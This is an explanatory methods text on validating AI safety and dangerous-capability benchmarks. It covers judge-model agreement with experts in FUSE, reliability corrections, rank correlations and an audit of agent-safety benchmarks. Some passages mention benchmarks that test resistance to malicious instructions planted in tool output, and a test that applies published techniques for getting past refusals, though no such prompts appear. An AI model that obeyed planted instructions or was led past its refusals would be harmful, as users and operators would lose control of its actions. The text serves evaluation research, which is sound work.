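In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology, then had experts check their judge model. They divided misuse into stages and scored each one separately, because a model that almost always refuses may still give a very usable answer when it does comply.

The first stage is knowledge, tested with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, so no judge is needed. The score comes from item response theory, a statistical method that places models' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover background science. On those 304 alone, the models' accuracy is 3.8 points lower on average, but their order hardly changes (rank correlation 0.93).

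In the second stage, defence, an automated agent presses each model for dangerous help over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, reads the whole conversation and gives up to 25 points on each of four aspects, including how well the model avoided leaking hazardous content. A score of 100 means the model resisted the agent's pressure throughout.

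For the third stage, harm, the models answer 200 open-ended questions, some taken from WMDP. The judge scores only the answers in which a model complied. It again gives four marks out of 25, for how complete the answer is, how feasible it is, how easily someone could get the resources, and how far it goes beyond public information. A total of 100 is the most dangerous score.

Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then marked fifty of the defence conversations and fifty of the harm answers. They saw neither the models' names nor the judge's scores. The table compares their marks with the judge's.

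| | Defence (100 = safest) | Harm (100 = most dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts' mean | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Average gap | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Median gap where most experts said "safe" | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Median gap where most experts said "borderline" | +33.2 | +25.5 |
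| Median gap where most experts said "unsafe" | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The experts agreed closely by most standards, although one was consistently stricter, scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for defence and 0.82 for harm, which just reaches Caban's threshold for deployment decisions, but the uncertainty intervals for both extend below 0.70.

### Why these scores can rank models but cannot measure danger

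The judge's defence scores were 23.8 points too high, which makes a model look safer than the experts think it is. Its harm scores were also too high, by 18.4 points, but that error makes the model's answers look more dangerous. If a regulator required an average defence score of 70, the fifty conversations would pass on the judge's scores but fail on the experts'.

Subtracting the average gap would not fix this, because the gap changes with severity. If the team took 23.8 points off every defence score, the judge's score for a typical conversation that the experts called safe would be about 20 points too low, while its score for a typical unsafe one, the kind that matters most, would still be about 22 points too high.

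If the judge seldom gives low marks, that alone could explain the pattern on both scales. Its marks exceed the experts' most where the experts give low marks, which is for unsafe conversations on the defence scale and harmless answers on the harm scale. The judge is close to the experts on the most harmful answers only because the experts also give those answers high harm marks.

The rank correlation can stay high despite all this because it depends only on the order of the answers. The ICC also takes the level of the scores into account, and it is only 0.51 between FUSE's judge and the experts on both scales. The judge's individual scores are even less trustworthy. On defence, about 95 per cent of them are expected to fall between 28 points below the experts' mean and 75 points above it.

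A more flexible correction might recover the level of the experts' ratings. Jin and colleagues tried one on the harm scale that can stretch or compress the judge's scores but cannot reverse their order. It changed the range of the models' average harm scores from 69.3–78.0 to 51.5–56.1. But such a correction is only as reliable as the sample it is based on. Of the fifty defence conversations that the experts rated, the judge had rated 31 safe, 11 borderline and 8 unsafe, so a similar correction for defence would rest on very few unsafe examples.

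The experts marked single answers, so their marks alone don't show whether the judge ranks models correctly. Fifty answers spread over 12 models is about four each, far too few to rank the models by expert opinion. The judge can still rank models well if its errors on single answers cancel out over hundreds of answers, but they will not cancel out if it consistently overrates some models relative to others.

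To check for such favouritism, Jin and colleagues had judge models from five other families rescore some of the material. On 90 defence conversations, four of the five had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.85 with the original judge, and the fifth reached 0.64. The original judge's defence ranking of all 12 models correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the other judges' average. The models' defence scores span 39 points, so moderate errors would not change the order of models that are far apart.

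The harm ranking is much weaker. On 360 answers, the other judges' scores correlated with the original judge's at only 0.42 to 0.58, and the two model rankings correlated at 0.78. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from OpenAI's own models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for the other families. This difference matters because all 12 models lie within 8.6 points of one another. As a rough check, subtracting 5.3 points (7.9 minus 2.6, the smallest difference) from each OpenAI model's score moves GPT-5.4 from fifth most harmful to eighth.

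Agreement between judge models can also make scores look more reliable than they are. On the defence scale, four of the five other judges agreed with the original judge more closely than the experts did. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but judge models may well share errors that experts do not make. Using several judges therefore does not remove the need to check them against people. Caban describes a study by Gurram in which a panel of three judge models reached a kappa of 0.43 with human raters, while a single judge reached 0.57 and the humans reached 0.84 with each other.

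One problem with FUSE's defence scores comes mainly from its marking rules, not its judge. The rules give nearly full marks when a model returns no text, because the user has received no help. Three of the Claude models returned nothing in 68 to 79 per cent of turns, probably because a filter removed the reply before it reached the user. In conversations without any empty replies, Claude Opus 4's defence score was 69.4 instead of 89.9, which would move it from sixth place to ninth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still scored above 98. Counting empty replies as safe is reasonable for measuring what a user of the service can obtain, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if the company changed the filter.

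### How much of the gap comes from the experts

When experts disagree, their ratings are an imperfect measure, and errors in the ratings lower any correlation with them. Some of the gap between the correlation of 0.63 on the harm scale and a perfect 1 could therefore come from those errors. Jin and colleagues do not estimate how much, but their figures make an estimate possible.

The ICC of 0.853 describes the reliability of a single expert's harm marks. The comparison with the judge used the mean of three experts, which is more reliable because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a mean of k raters from the reliability r of one:

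reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three experts, this gives a reliability of 3 × 0.853 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.853), or about 0.95. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of this reliability estimates what the correlation would be if the experts were perfectly reliable. The result is 0.627 ÷ 0.972, or about 0.64. The same calculation raises the correlation for defence from 0.78 to 0.79.

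Disagreement among the experts therefore explains almost none of the shortfall. It would explain all of the shortfall on the harm scale only if the reliability of their mean rating were as low as 0.39 (0.627 squared), which corresponds to a single expert's ICC of about 0.18. Even if that ICC were 0.76, the bottom of its reported interval, the corrected correlation would rise only to 0.66.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the experts are interchangeable and that their errors are independent and similar in size. The strict expert doesn't fit these assumptions very well. However, the ICC that FUSE reports already counts strictness as error, and if the strict expert's harm marks are stretched to cover the full scale, the ICC rises to 0.91 and the correction becomes even smaller. The correction was also derived for Pearson correlations, so applying it to a rank correlation is an approximation.

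The assumption that the experts' errors are independent is more worrying. Three specialists with similar training might make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then overstate their reliability. Some of the shortfall could then come from the experts' errors, but no calculation based on their agreement could reveal it. The correction also leaves out inconsistency in the judge's own marking, which is part of the judge's performance and so does not excuse the shortfall.

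The judge's higher scores are even harder to attribute to the experts. On defence, the experts' individual averages were 51.2, 62.1 and 62.9, and the judge's was 82.5. On harm, theirs were 36.3, 43.7 and 46.1, and the judge's was 60.4. On both scales, the gap between the judge and the most generous expert was larger than the gap between the most generous and strictest experts. Rescaling the strict expert's harm marks reduces the gap between the judge's average and the experts' overall average only from 18.4 to 15.4 points.

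When the experts' consensus is an average, a judge can match it more closely than the experts match one another, although Jin and colleagues say it cannot. On the harm scale, a perfect judge should correlate with the mean of these three experts at about 0.97, the square root of the mean's reliability, which is well above the experts' agreement with one another of 0.85. The usual rule that human agreement limits a judge's agreement works better when the judge is compared with individual people. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the judge agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. Most of the judge's errors were too lenient, which the paper considers the better kind of error for ranking models. On a scale like FUSE's defence score, leniency means calling unsafe conversations safe.

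### A closer match in computer security

Some judges agree with experts far more closely than FUSE's does. *SecRespond* (2026) tests whether AI agents can deal with a computer network that an intruder has already broken into. Three judge models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, score the agents' work at set checkpoints, and the benchmark uses the average of their scores. To check these scores, the researchers drew 60 checkpoints at random across all ten simulated networks and had a security expert grade them with the same guide, without seeing the judges' scores.

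The expert's and judges' marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa of 0.94. They differed by only 0.15 points on average and were within one point of each other at 98 per cent of checkpoints. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, so they were unlikely to exaggerate what the agents could do. No judge gave noticeably higher marks to models from its own family, unlike GPT-4o-mini in FUSE.

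The most likely reason for *SecRespond*'s better result is that its questions were more factual. It is easier to establish whether an agent found the compromised account than how usable a piece of dangerous advice would be. In FUSE, too, agreement was closer on whether a model held firm than on how harmful its answer was. But *SecRespond* used only one expert, so we can't tell whether the judges match security experts in general or only this one. Its figures support using the judges' scores as a measure of level better than FUSE's do, but two or three more experts would make that case much stronger.

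### Error or real disagreement about harm

Some people who build safety benchmarks don't see low agreement between experts as a sign that something has gone wrong, although it usually is one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The five worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and none described working on weapons.

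Two people treated disagreement among expert raters as an obstacle. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. His team held training sessions and long group discussions with the experts, followed by several rounds of rating. The other described reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and wanted the field to put more effort into making ratings reliable.

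A third developer, who works on representing different groups' values, thought that safety is subjective and gave the example of stereotypes, which differ between parts of the world. She wanted benchmarks to record the whole range of views instead of pushing raters towards one correct answer.

Experts rating dangerous capabilities can disagree about different kinds of questions. Two virologists may disagree about whether a step in a protocol would work. That question has an answer, and clearer instructions, a discussion or a harmless laboratory test might settle it. They may also disagree about how much a piece of advice adds to the danger if a determined person could find it in a textbook. Their answers will depend on what they think holds novices back, and training them to give the same score would only hide that disagreement.

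Jin and colleagues found that, of the four parts of the harm score, experts agreed least about how far an answer went beyond public information (alpha = 0.54). Two experts gave average marks of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, while the third gave 9.8. This part is the most closely related to uplift, but the overall ICC of 0.85 does not reflect the low agreement on it.

When experts disagree, a team can learn more by asking for their reasons. If one expert knew of a published source that the others had missed, the others can correct their ratings. If they all know the same sources but disagree about whether a novice would find and understand them, the disagreement is about the threat model, and the team should report the separate ratings and show whether its conclusion depends on which expert is right.

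Once raters have discussed their ratings, they are no longer independent. They may agree more afterwards because they have corrected mistakes, or because the most confident person persuaded the others. The safest course is to record ratings before any discussion and again afterwards, and to publish both sets.

Dividing a vague judgement into factual questions also raises agreement. Caban and three language models independently coded the 55 papers in the survey of agreement statistics. They agreed well on which statistic a paper had reported (alpha 0.83), but less on whether it suited the study (0.54). *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, replaced general quality ratings with a fixed checklist for each question, and the correlation between judge models rose from 0.35 to 0.82. But a checklist can raise agreement simply by settling in advance the points raters would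 have disputed. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared the new scores with experts' ratings, so the marking could be better or just more uniform.

A judge model's agreement with experts can also become outdated. Four of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed had not updated their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to, mainly because of the cost and a lack of incentive. One of them did not know whether anyone used his. The developers in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks for their safety decisions. Five people, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, cannot represent the whole field. But if their experience is common, many judge models are probably marking answers from models on which no expert has ever tested them.

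## Comparing a new evaluation with existing benchmarks

Experts can confirm that a team has marked its answers correctly, but that does not show that the answers measure the ability the team cares about. Teams usually check this next by comparing how the new evaluation and an established benchmark rank models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) describes this as the most common way to validate a benchmark, although the field has no standard procedure for it.

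A careful team names the construct it wants to measure, chooses comparators, predicts each correlation, selects a panel of models, and runs the new evaluation and the comparators under the same conditions. It then calculates each correlation with an uncertainty interval, adjusts for general capability, and publishes every comparison, including those that contradicted its predictions. A team that skips these steps can find agreement between its evaluation and almost any benchmark.

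### Making predictions before seeing the scores

Suppose the team with two hundred virology problems defines its construct as skill at diagnosing failed virology experiments from a written description. That is much narrower than "biological danger", and this makes it easier to choose benchmarks to compare against. The VCT is an obvious choice because different people wrote it to measure nearly the same skill. ProtocolQA measures a less similar skill, and a contract law exam measures an unrelated one.

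A benchmark's title is a poor guide to its contents. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (*BenchBrowser*, 2026) built a search tool that finds questions on a given subject across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. In one of their examples, the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked almost last on sentence-completion questions about the same religion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks by features such as the source of the danger, the realism of the setting and the scoring method. A team can use this classification to find a benchmark that measures the same thing as its own evaluation but by a different method, since agreement between different methods is better evidence than agreement between similar ones.

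The team should then write down the sign and size it expects for each correlation. The tests' reliability limits how high a correlation can be. If the new test has a reliability of 0.8 and the VCT 0.7, their expected correlation is at most the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.75, even if both measure the same skill. For this reason *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which studies correlations across 56 benchmarks, left out those with unreliable model rankings. The correlation with an unrelated test gives a practical lower limit. If the team expects a correlation of about 0.4 with the law exam, it might predict one between 0.55 and 0.75 with the VCT.

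The sign of a correlation is easy to get wrong because some scores rise with danger and others with safety. In FUSE, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of +0.56 between hazardous knowledge and defence across their 12 models. A high defence score means a safer model, so the two scores tend to rank the models' danger in opposite orders. A team that had predicted only "a moderate correlation" could have presented this result as agreement.

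### Choosing models and running both tests

Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, picked at random from a range of sizes, designs and training methods. The audit described below shows why the models should also come from a range of developers. The team should settle the list before it sees any scores, because dropping one awkward model from a small panel can change the result considerably.

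Both tests should use the same version of each model, with the same tools and time limits wherever the tasks allow. Using developers' published scores saves money, but each developer may have used different prompts and settings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore measured every model's general knowledge themselves in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of benchmarks for AI agents.

A comparison also needs a rule for scoring unusable answers. On one of the audited benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output for only 116 of 300 items and behaved safely in 32 per cent of those. If the unusable answers count as failures, its score over all 300 items falls to 12 per cent and it would rank 21st of 22 models. If they count as safe, its score rises to 74 per cent and it would rank 16th.

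Running each model once is often not enough. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that scores often vary more between repeated runs than the simplest statistical model predicts, especially for agents (AI systems that act through tools). When this happens, an uncertainty interval that accounts only for the limited number of questions will be too narrow.

### Calculating the rank correlation

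Spearman's formula starts with d, the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. For n models with no ties:

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here are invented scores for six models.

| Model | New test (%) | VCT (%) | Rank on new test | Rank on VCT | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 54 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 52 | 47 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 44 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
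| E | 38 | 39 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 22 | 31 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 210, or 0.77. Model D contributes half of the total because it moves two places, which squares to 4.

Some researchers instead use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here the tests agree on 12 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 3, so tau is 0.60. A team that requires "a correlation of at least 0.7" would therefore meet its requirement with the other statistic but not with tau.

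The usual textbook interval uses Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). The method then adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3) and converts both ends back. For the six models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.97, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with no relationship. Fisher's method suits Pearson correlations and is only approximate for ranks, but it gives a fair idea of how many models a team needs. The next table shows the interval for a correlation of 0.70.

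| Models in panel | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

Statistical methods can also disagree when a result is borderline. For FUSE's correlation of +0.56, resampling the 12 models gave an interval of 0.02 to 0.88, which just excludes zero. A permutation test, which shuffles the scores to see how often chance alone produces a correlation this large, gave a probability of 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Jin and colleagues sensibly treat neither result as confirmation.

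### Adjusting for general capability

General capability raises a model's score on many benchmarks at once, so two tests can agree without having anything more specific in common. A partial correlation estimates how closely they would agree among models with the same general capability. If A and B are the two tests and C is a measure of general capability, then:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

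Suppose the new test and its comparator have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with general capability. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, between the two tests, which is 0.0775 less than the observed 0.80. Dividing this difference by 1 − 0.7225, or 0.2775, gives a partial correlation of about 0.28, so the tests still share something beyond general capability, but far less than the raw correlation would imply.

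The adjusted figure depends heavily on how well the team measures general capability. If each test's correlation with that measure were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.44. At 0.90, it would be −0.05. The interval is also wide. With 12 models, a partial correlation of 0.28 has an interval of roughly −0.39 to 0.75, using the textbook formula with √(n − 4) in place of √(n − 3) to account for the one measure adjusted for. A team should publish the raw and adjusted figures together and name the measure it used for the adjustment.

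### How BenchBench tested the choices

Perlitz and colleagues showed in 2024 how easily these choices can change a conclusion. They collected existing results for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks and calculated how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed, mostly using Kendall's tau. They released their method as a software package, BenchBench.

AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had an average agreement of 0.68 with six other benchmarks. Agreement was lowest with MT-Bench (0.57) and highest with Chatbot Arena (0.82), although researchers consider those two to measure similar abilities. Reporting only the highest figure would have made AlpacaEval's agreement with existing benchmarks look stronger than it was. Publishing the lower figures as well prevents this and lets readers investigate why the benchmarks disagreed.

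The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength than across a wide range. This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because decisions about release usually concern the newest and strongest models. FUSE's panel runs from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5, and almost any two knowledge tests would rank those two models in the same order. A high correlation over such a panel is weak evidence that the tests would rank this year's leading models alike, so Perlitz and colleagues advise also reporting agreement for groups of closely ranked models.

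They also recommend combining several suitable comparators into one reference by averaging how often each model beats the others. They then compare the new benchmark's agreement with this reference to other benchmarks' agreement with it, rather than to a fixed threshold. Together with better model selection, these changes cut the standard deviation of the correlations from 0.31 to 0.10.

Averaging benchmarks into a combined reference makes the result more stable but not necessarily more valid. If every benchmark in the reference mostly reflects general capability, their average will consistently measure general capability. The threshold is also lenient. A new benchmark passes if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the average agreement, and about 84 per cent of benchmarks would pass if agreement were normally distributed.

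A team evaluating dangerous capabilities may not have enough existing benchmarks to combine for a comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared agent leaderboards with combined outside references, but its results were still substantially uncertain because few benchmarks from the same period covered the same models. The shortage is probably worse for tests whose makers keep the questions secret.

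### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In their audit, Wang and colleagues applied much of this procedure to four benchmarks. They wanted to find out whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety score in place of another. They ran each benchmark's official code and scorer on up to 22 models released in 2024–25 by nine developers. These benchmarks test how safely a model behaves more than how much harm it could help someone do, but a team can compare dangerous-capability evaluations in the same way.

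| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Say whether records of agents' past actions are safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to requests for harmful tasks with several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do workplace tasks while ignoring planted instructions | 5 |

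The audit's firmest finding is that R-Judge's scoring rule would rank a program that always answered "unsafe" above five of the 21 real models, even though all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). The program would have a recall of 1 and, because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527. Its F1 would therefore be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690, while the five models scored between 0.30 and 0.57.

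Using R-Judge's F1 as a comparator would reward agreement with this flaw. The choice of score also changes what R-Judge seems to measure. Its F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while its specificity (the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe) correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 when the audit covered just nine models.

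The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 in the first seven models but +0.02 in all 18. The first result could have suggested excessive caution, with models that avoided harmful tasks also tending to see danger in harmless records. But when Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The standard 95% confidence interval for −0.64 with seven models is about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes zero, so even this simple calculation would have given reason to doubt the first result.

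The later figure doesn't prove that the two scores are unrelated either, because leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

The three benchmarks with enough data ranked the 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well. This matters a great deal if a team uses AgentHarm to validate a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the score does not distinguish models that can't do the task from models that refuse but may be able to do it.

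Too few questions probably didn't cause these disagreements, since two random halves of the same benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order for all three benchmarks. A better explanation is that the benchmarks test different things, and Wang and colleagues had not expected them all to agree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* points out that training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help it resist planted instructions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test resistance to planted instructions, agreed most closely, but only five models had AgentDojo scores, too few to judge.

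The clearest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance. In that test, models received 50 forbidden requests in three versions, each using a published technique for getting past refusals. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), scores on the two tests correlated at +0.72 across 19 models. The compliance test's corresponding correlations with R-Judge's specificity and InjecAgent were −0.11 and +0.21, so it did not agree with every safety benchmark.

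This is decent convergent evidence, but only for a narrow claim, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Both also use OpenAI models as judges, so a shared bias could contribute to the correlation. That explanation is less likely because the correlation was still 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model. They also compared AgentHarm with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, expecting little relationship, and found a correlation of −0.23 after adjustment. With so few models, they could reliably have detected only a correlation of about 0.62 or more, so this result is weak evidence that AgentHarm measures something separate from competence.

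Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and nobody independently recorded when they wrote their notes. They therefore rightly call the whole analysis exploratory, so the +0.72 still needs to be tested on models outside the original panel.

### Why 19 models are not 19 independent cases

The textbook interval for a partial correlation of 0.72 with 19 models runs from about 0.38 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues report a much wider one, from 0.17 to 0.97. The textbook calculation assumes that the models are independent, but they came from only eight developers.

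A developer often trains its models on similar data and uses similar methods to teach them what to refuse. Some smaller models also learn directly from the outputs of larger ones. Models from the same developer can therefore score alike. On InjecAgent, all six OpenAI models in the 18-model panel scored between 0.87 and 0.94, while the three Llama models, from Meta, scored between 0.31 and 0.35. Adding a seventh OpenAI model would give a team little evidence about whether InjecAgent agrees with another test in general, because its results might mostly repeat those of the other six.

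Resampling by developer accounts for this. The calculation draws eight developers at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of the models from each developer drawn. It calculates the correlation for that group, repeats this for every possible draw, and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Some draws leave out OpenAI and others count it several times, so the range widens if one developer is largely responsible for the correlation.

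The lower end of the wider interval, 0.17, is about what the textbook formula would give for 11 independent models, so by this rough measure the 19 models are only as informative as 11 independent ones. The interval is uncertain because it comes from resampling only eight developers, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a description of their panel rather than a formal test.

Missing scores are a further problem. Two models had no usable AgentHarm scores, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores that those models could have received. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval from resampling developers would have run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero. A team can reduce both problems by adding models from new developers before adding more from the same ones. This may be impossible for a claim about leading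 models, because only a handful of companies make them.

### When nobody has validated the comparator

A larger panel would not help if the comparator measured the wrong thing. Suppose a new test correlates at 0.7 with its comparator, and the comparator correlates at 0.7 with the real ability to help a novice. The new test's correlation with that ability could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, because whatever the two tests both measure might be unrelated to the ability. If both correlations were 0.9, the lowest possible value would be 0.62, which is much more reassuring. But evaluators almost never know how well the comparator correlates with the ability, because measuring that would require outcome evidence they lack.

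Many benchmarks used for comparison have not passed more basic checks either. Bean and colleagues found no evidence of validity in almost half of the benchmark papers they reviewed. In *MEQA*, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) rated nine sets of cybersecurity questions from 1 to 5 on 44 points of design. The cyber part of WMDP had the second-highest average, 3.5, and the lowest average was 2.7. Most did badly on reliability and on whether models' answers stay consistent when a question is reworded. Because these ratings assess design rather than how the tests perform, they cannot show that any one benchmark is invalid, but they suggest that a team should check a well-known cyber benchmark's reliability before choosing it.

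Two measures can also agree because they share a fault. FUSE's defence score correlated at 0.87 with the share of harmful requests that produced no usable help, as expected if both measure refusal. But both scores also count empty replies as safe, so the scoring rules created part of the agreement. Questions that appear in both tests can also create agreement. Jin and colleagues caution that the precision of FUSE's knowledge scores does not show that those scores are valid outside its own set of questions.

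Treating an unvalidated benchmark as the standard can make a new test worse. If a team keeps revising its questions until the scores agree with WMDP, it may remove the questions that measure practical help better than WMDP does. Comparing the test with several benchmarks that have different weaknesses is safer than using one, because a single flaw is less likely to explain agreement with all of them. The team still needs a reason besides this agreement to trust at least one of the benchmarks, such as a trial showing that people achieve more with help from models that score highly on it.

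### When the correlation is too high

If the comparator is sound, a very high correlation suggests that the new test may be redundant. Two tests that correlate at 0.98 over a suitable panel rank the models almost identically, so the second adds hardly any information about which model is more capable. Redundant tests can also show a lower correlation, because measurement error reduces it. If the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the team can expect a correlation of at most about 0.75, even if both measure the same thing. A prediction of the correlation should therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one, unless the team is deliberately making a substitute for the existing test.

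A substitute for an older benchmark can be useful if it costs less to run, contains less hazardous material, or distinguishes between models that all score near the maximum on the older one. It could also show more accurately whether models have reached a dangerous level, which rank correlation does not measure. The team should state which advantage it claims and provide separate evidence for it.

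If the new test is meant to improve on the old one, the most useful evidence comes from models that the two tests rank differently. In the invented example, model D ranks fourth on the new test and last on the VCT. The team could give specialists D's answers to both tests, without the scores, and ask which answers would help someone fix the experiment. If the specialists find D's advice on the VCT's problems sound, the VCT's answer key or all-or-nothing marking is probably at fault. If they find its advice on the new problems vague or wrong, the new test is scoring answers too generously.

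## Ruling out general capability and test format

When two tests rank a model differently, specialists can read its answers to look for the reason, but agreement is harder to explain. Two virology troubleshooting tests may rank models alike because both measure troubleshooting, but general capability or a shared method can also make the rankings match. For example, skill at eliminating wrong options raises a model's score on any multiple-choice test. If two tests use the same judge model, giving the kind of answer the judge scores highly raises a model's score on both.

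A partial correlation can adjust for general capability, but not for test format. To separate general capability and format from the dangerous capability being measured, a team needs tests that vary in both subject and method.

### Campbell and Fiske's grid

Campbell and Fiske described every test as a "trait-method unit", a construct combined with one way of measuring it. A single test cannot show how much the construct and the method each contribute to the scores, so they proposed measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

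The grid below uses invented figures for three constructs, each tested with multiple-choice questions (MC) and with written answers that a judge model marks. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold figures compare the same construct across the two methods.

| | MC virology troubleshooting | MC biology | MC law | Written troubleshooting | Written biology | Written law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
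| MC virology troubleshooting | (0.85) | | | | | |
| MC biology | 0.70 | (0.88) | | | | |
| MC law | 0.60 | 0.62 | (0.86) | | | |
| Written troubleshooting | **0.58** | 0.50 | 0.38 | (0.88) | | |
| Written biology | 0.49 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.72 | (0.89) | |
| Written law | 0.37 | 0.41 | **0.56** | 0.66 | 0.67 | (0.87) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first is that the bold figures should be well above zero, as they are here. The second is that each bold figure should exceed the figures around it that share neither construct nor method. Troubleshooting meets this requirement because 0.58 is higher than 0.50, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.37. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it, trivial as it may seem.

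The third requirement, which is harder to meet, is that a test should correlate more strongly with a test of the same construct in a different format than with a test of a different construct in the same format. The multiple-choice troubleshooting test fails, because it correlates at 0.58 with written troubleshooting but at 0.70 with multiple-choice biology and even at 0.60 with multiple-choice law. The last requirement is that the correlations between constructs follow the same pattern throughout the grid. This requirement is met, because troubleshooting and biology are always the most closely correlated pair.

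The grid also roughly shows where agreement comes from. Multiple-choice troubleshooting and written law share neither subject nor format, so their correlation of 0.37 probably reflects general capability. Sharing a format raises the correlation to 0.60 and sharing a subject raises it to 0.58, so the two matter about equally. If the team had compared its multiple-choice test only with another multiple-choice troubleshooting test, general capability, format and subject together would have produced a correlation of about 0.8, and the team could easily have attributed all of it to troubleshooting.

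Real grids can look much worse. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A general good or bad opinion of each classmate would explain this pattern. In a 1937 animal experiment, hunger and thirst measured with the same activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest.

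Whether something counts as part of the method or the construct depends on the tester's purpose. Refusals are an unwanted part of the method in a test of what a model knows about virology, but they are the construct in a test of its safeguards. A grid also needs at least two methods for each construct. In FUSE, Jin and colleagues use only one for each, with multiple choice for knowledge and a judge model for defence and harm. A weak correlation between knowledge and defence could therefore come from differences between either the constructs or the methods.

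Later statistical versions of the grid are designed to estimate the influence of construct and method separately. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal for updating the grid, these models often fail to reach a stable solution and do not always distinguish the two influences clearly. Comparing the figures by eye is cruder, but anyone can check the comparison.

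### The same comparison across 48 benchmarks

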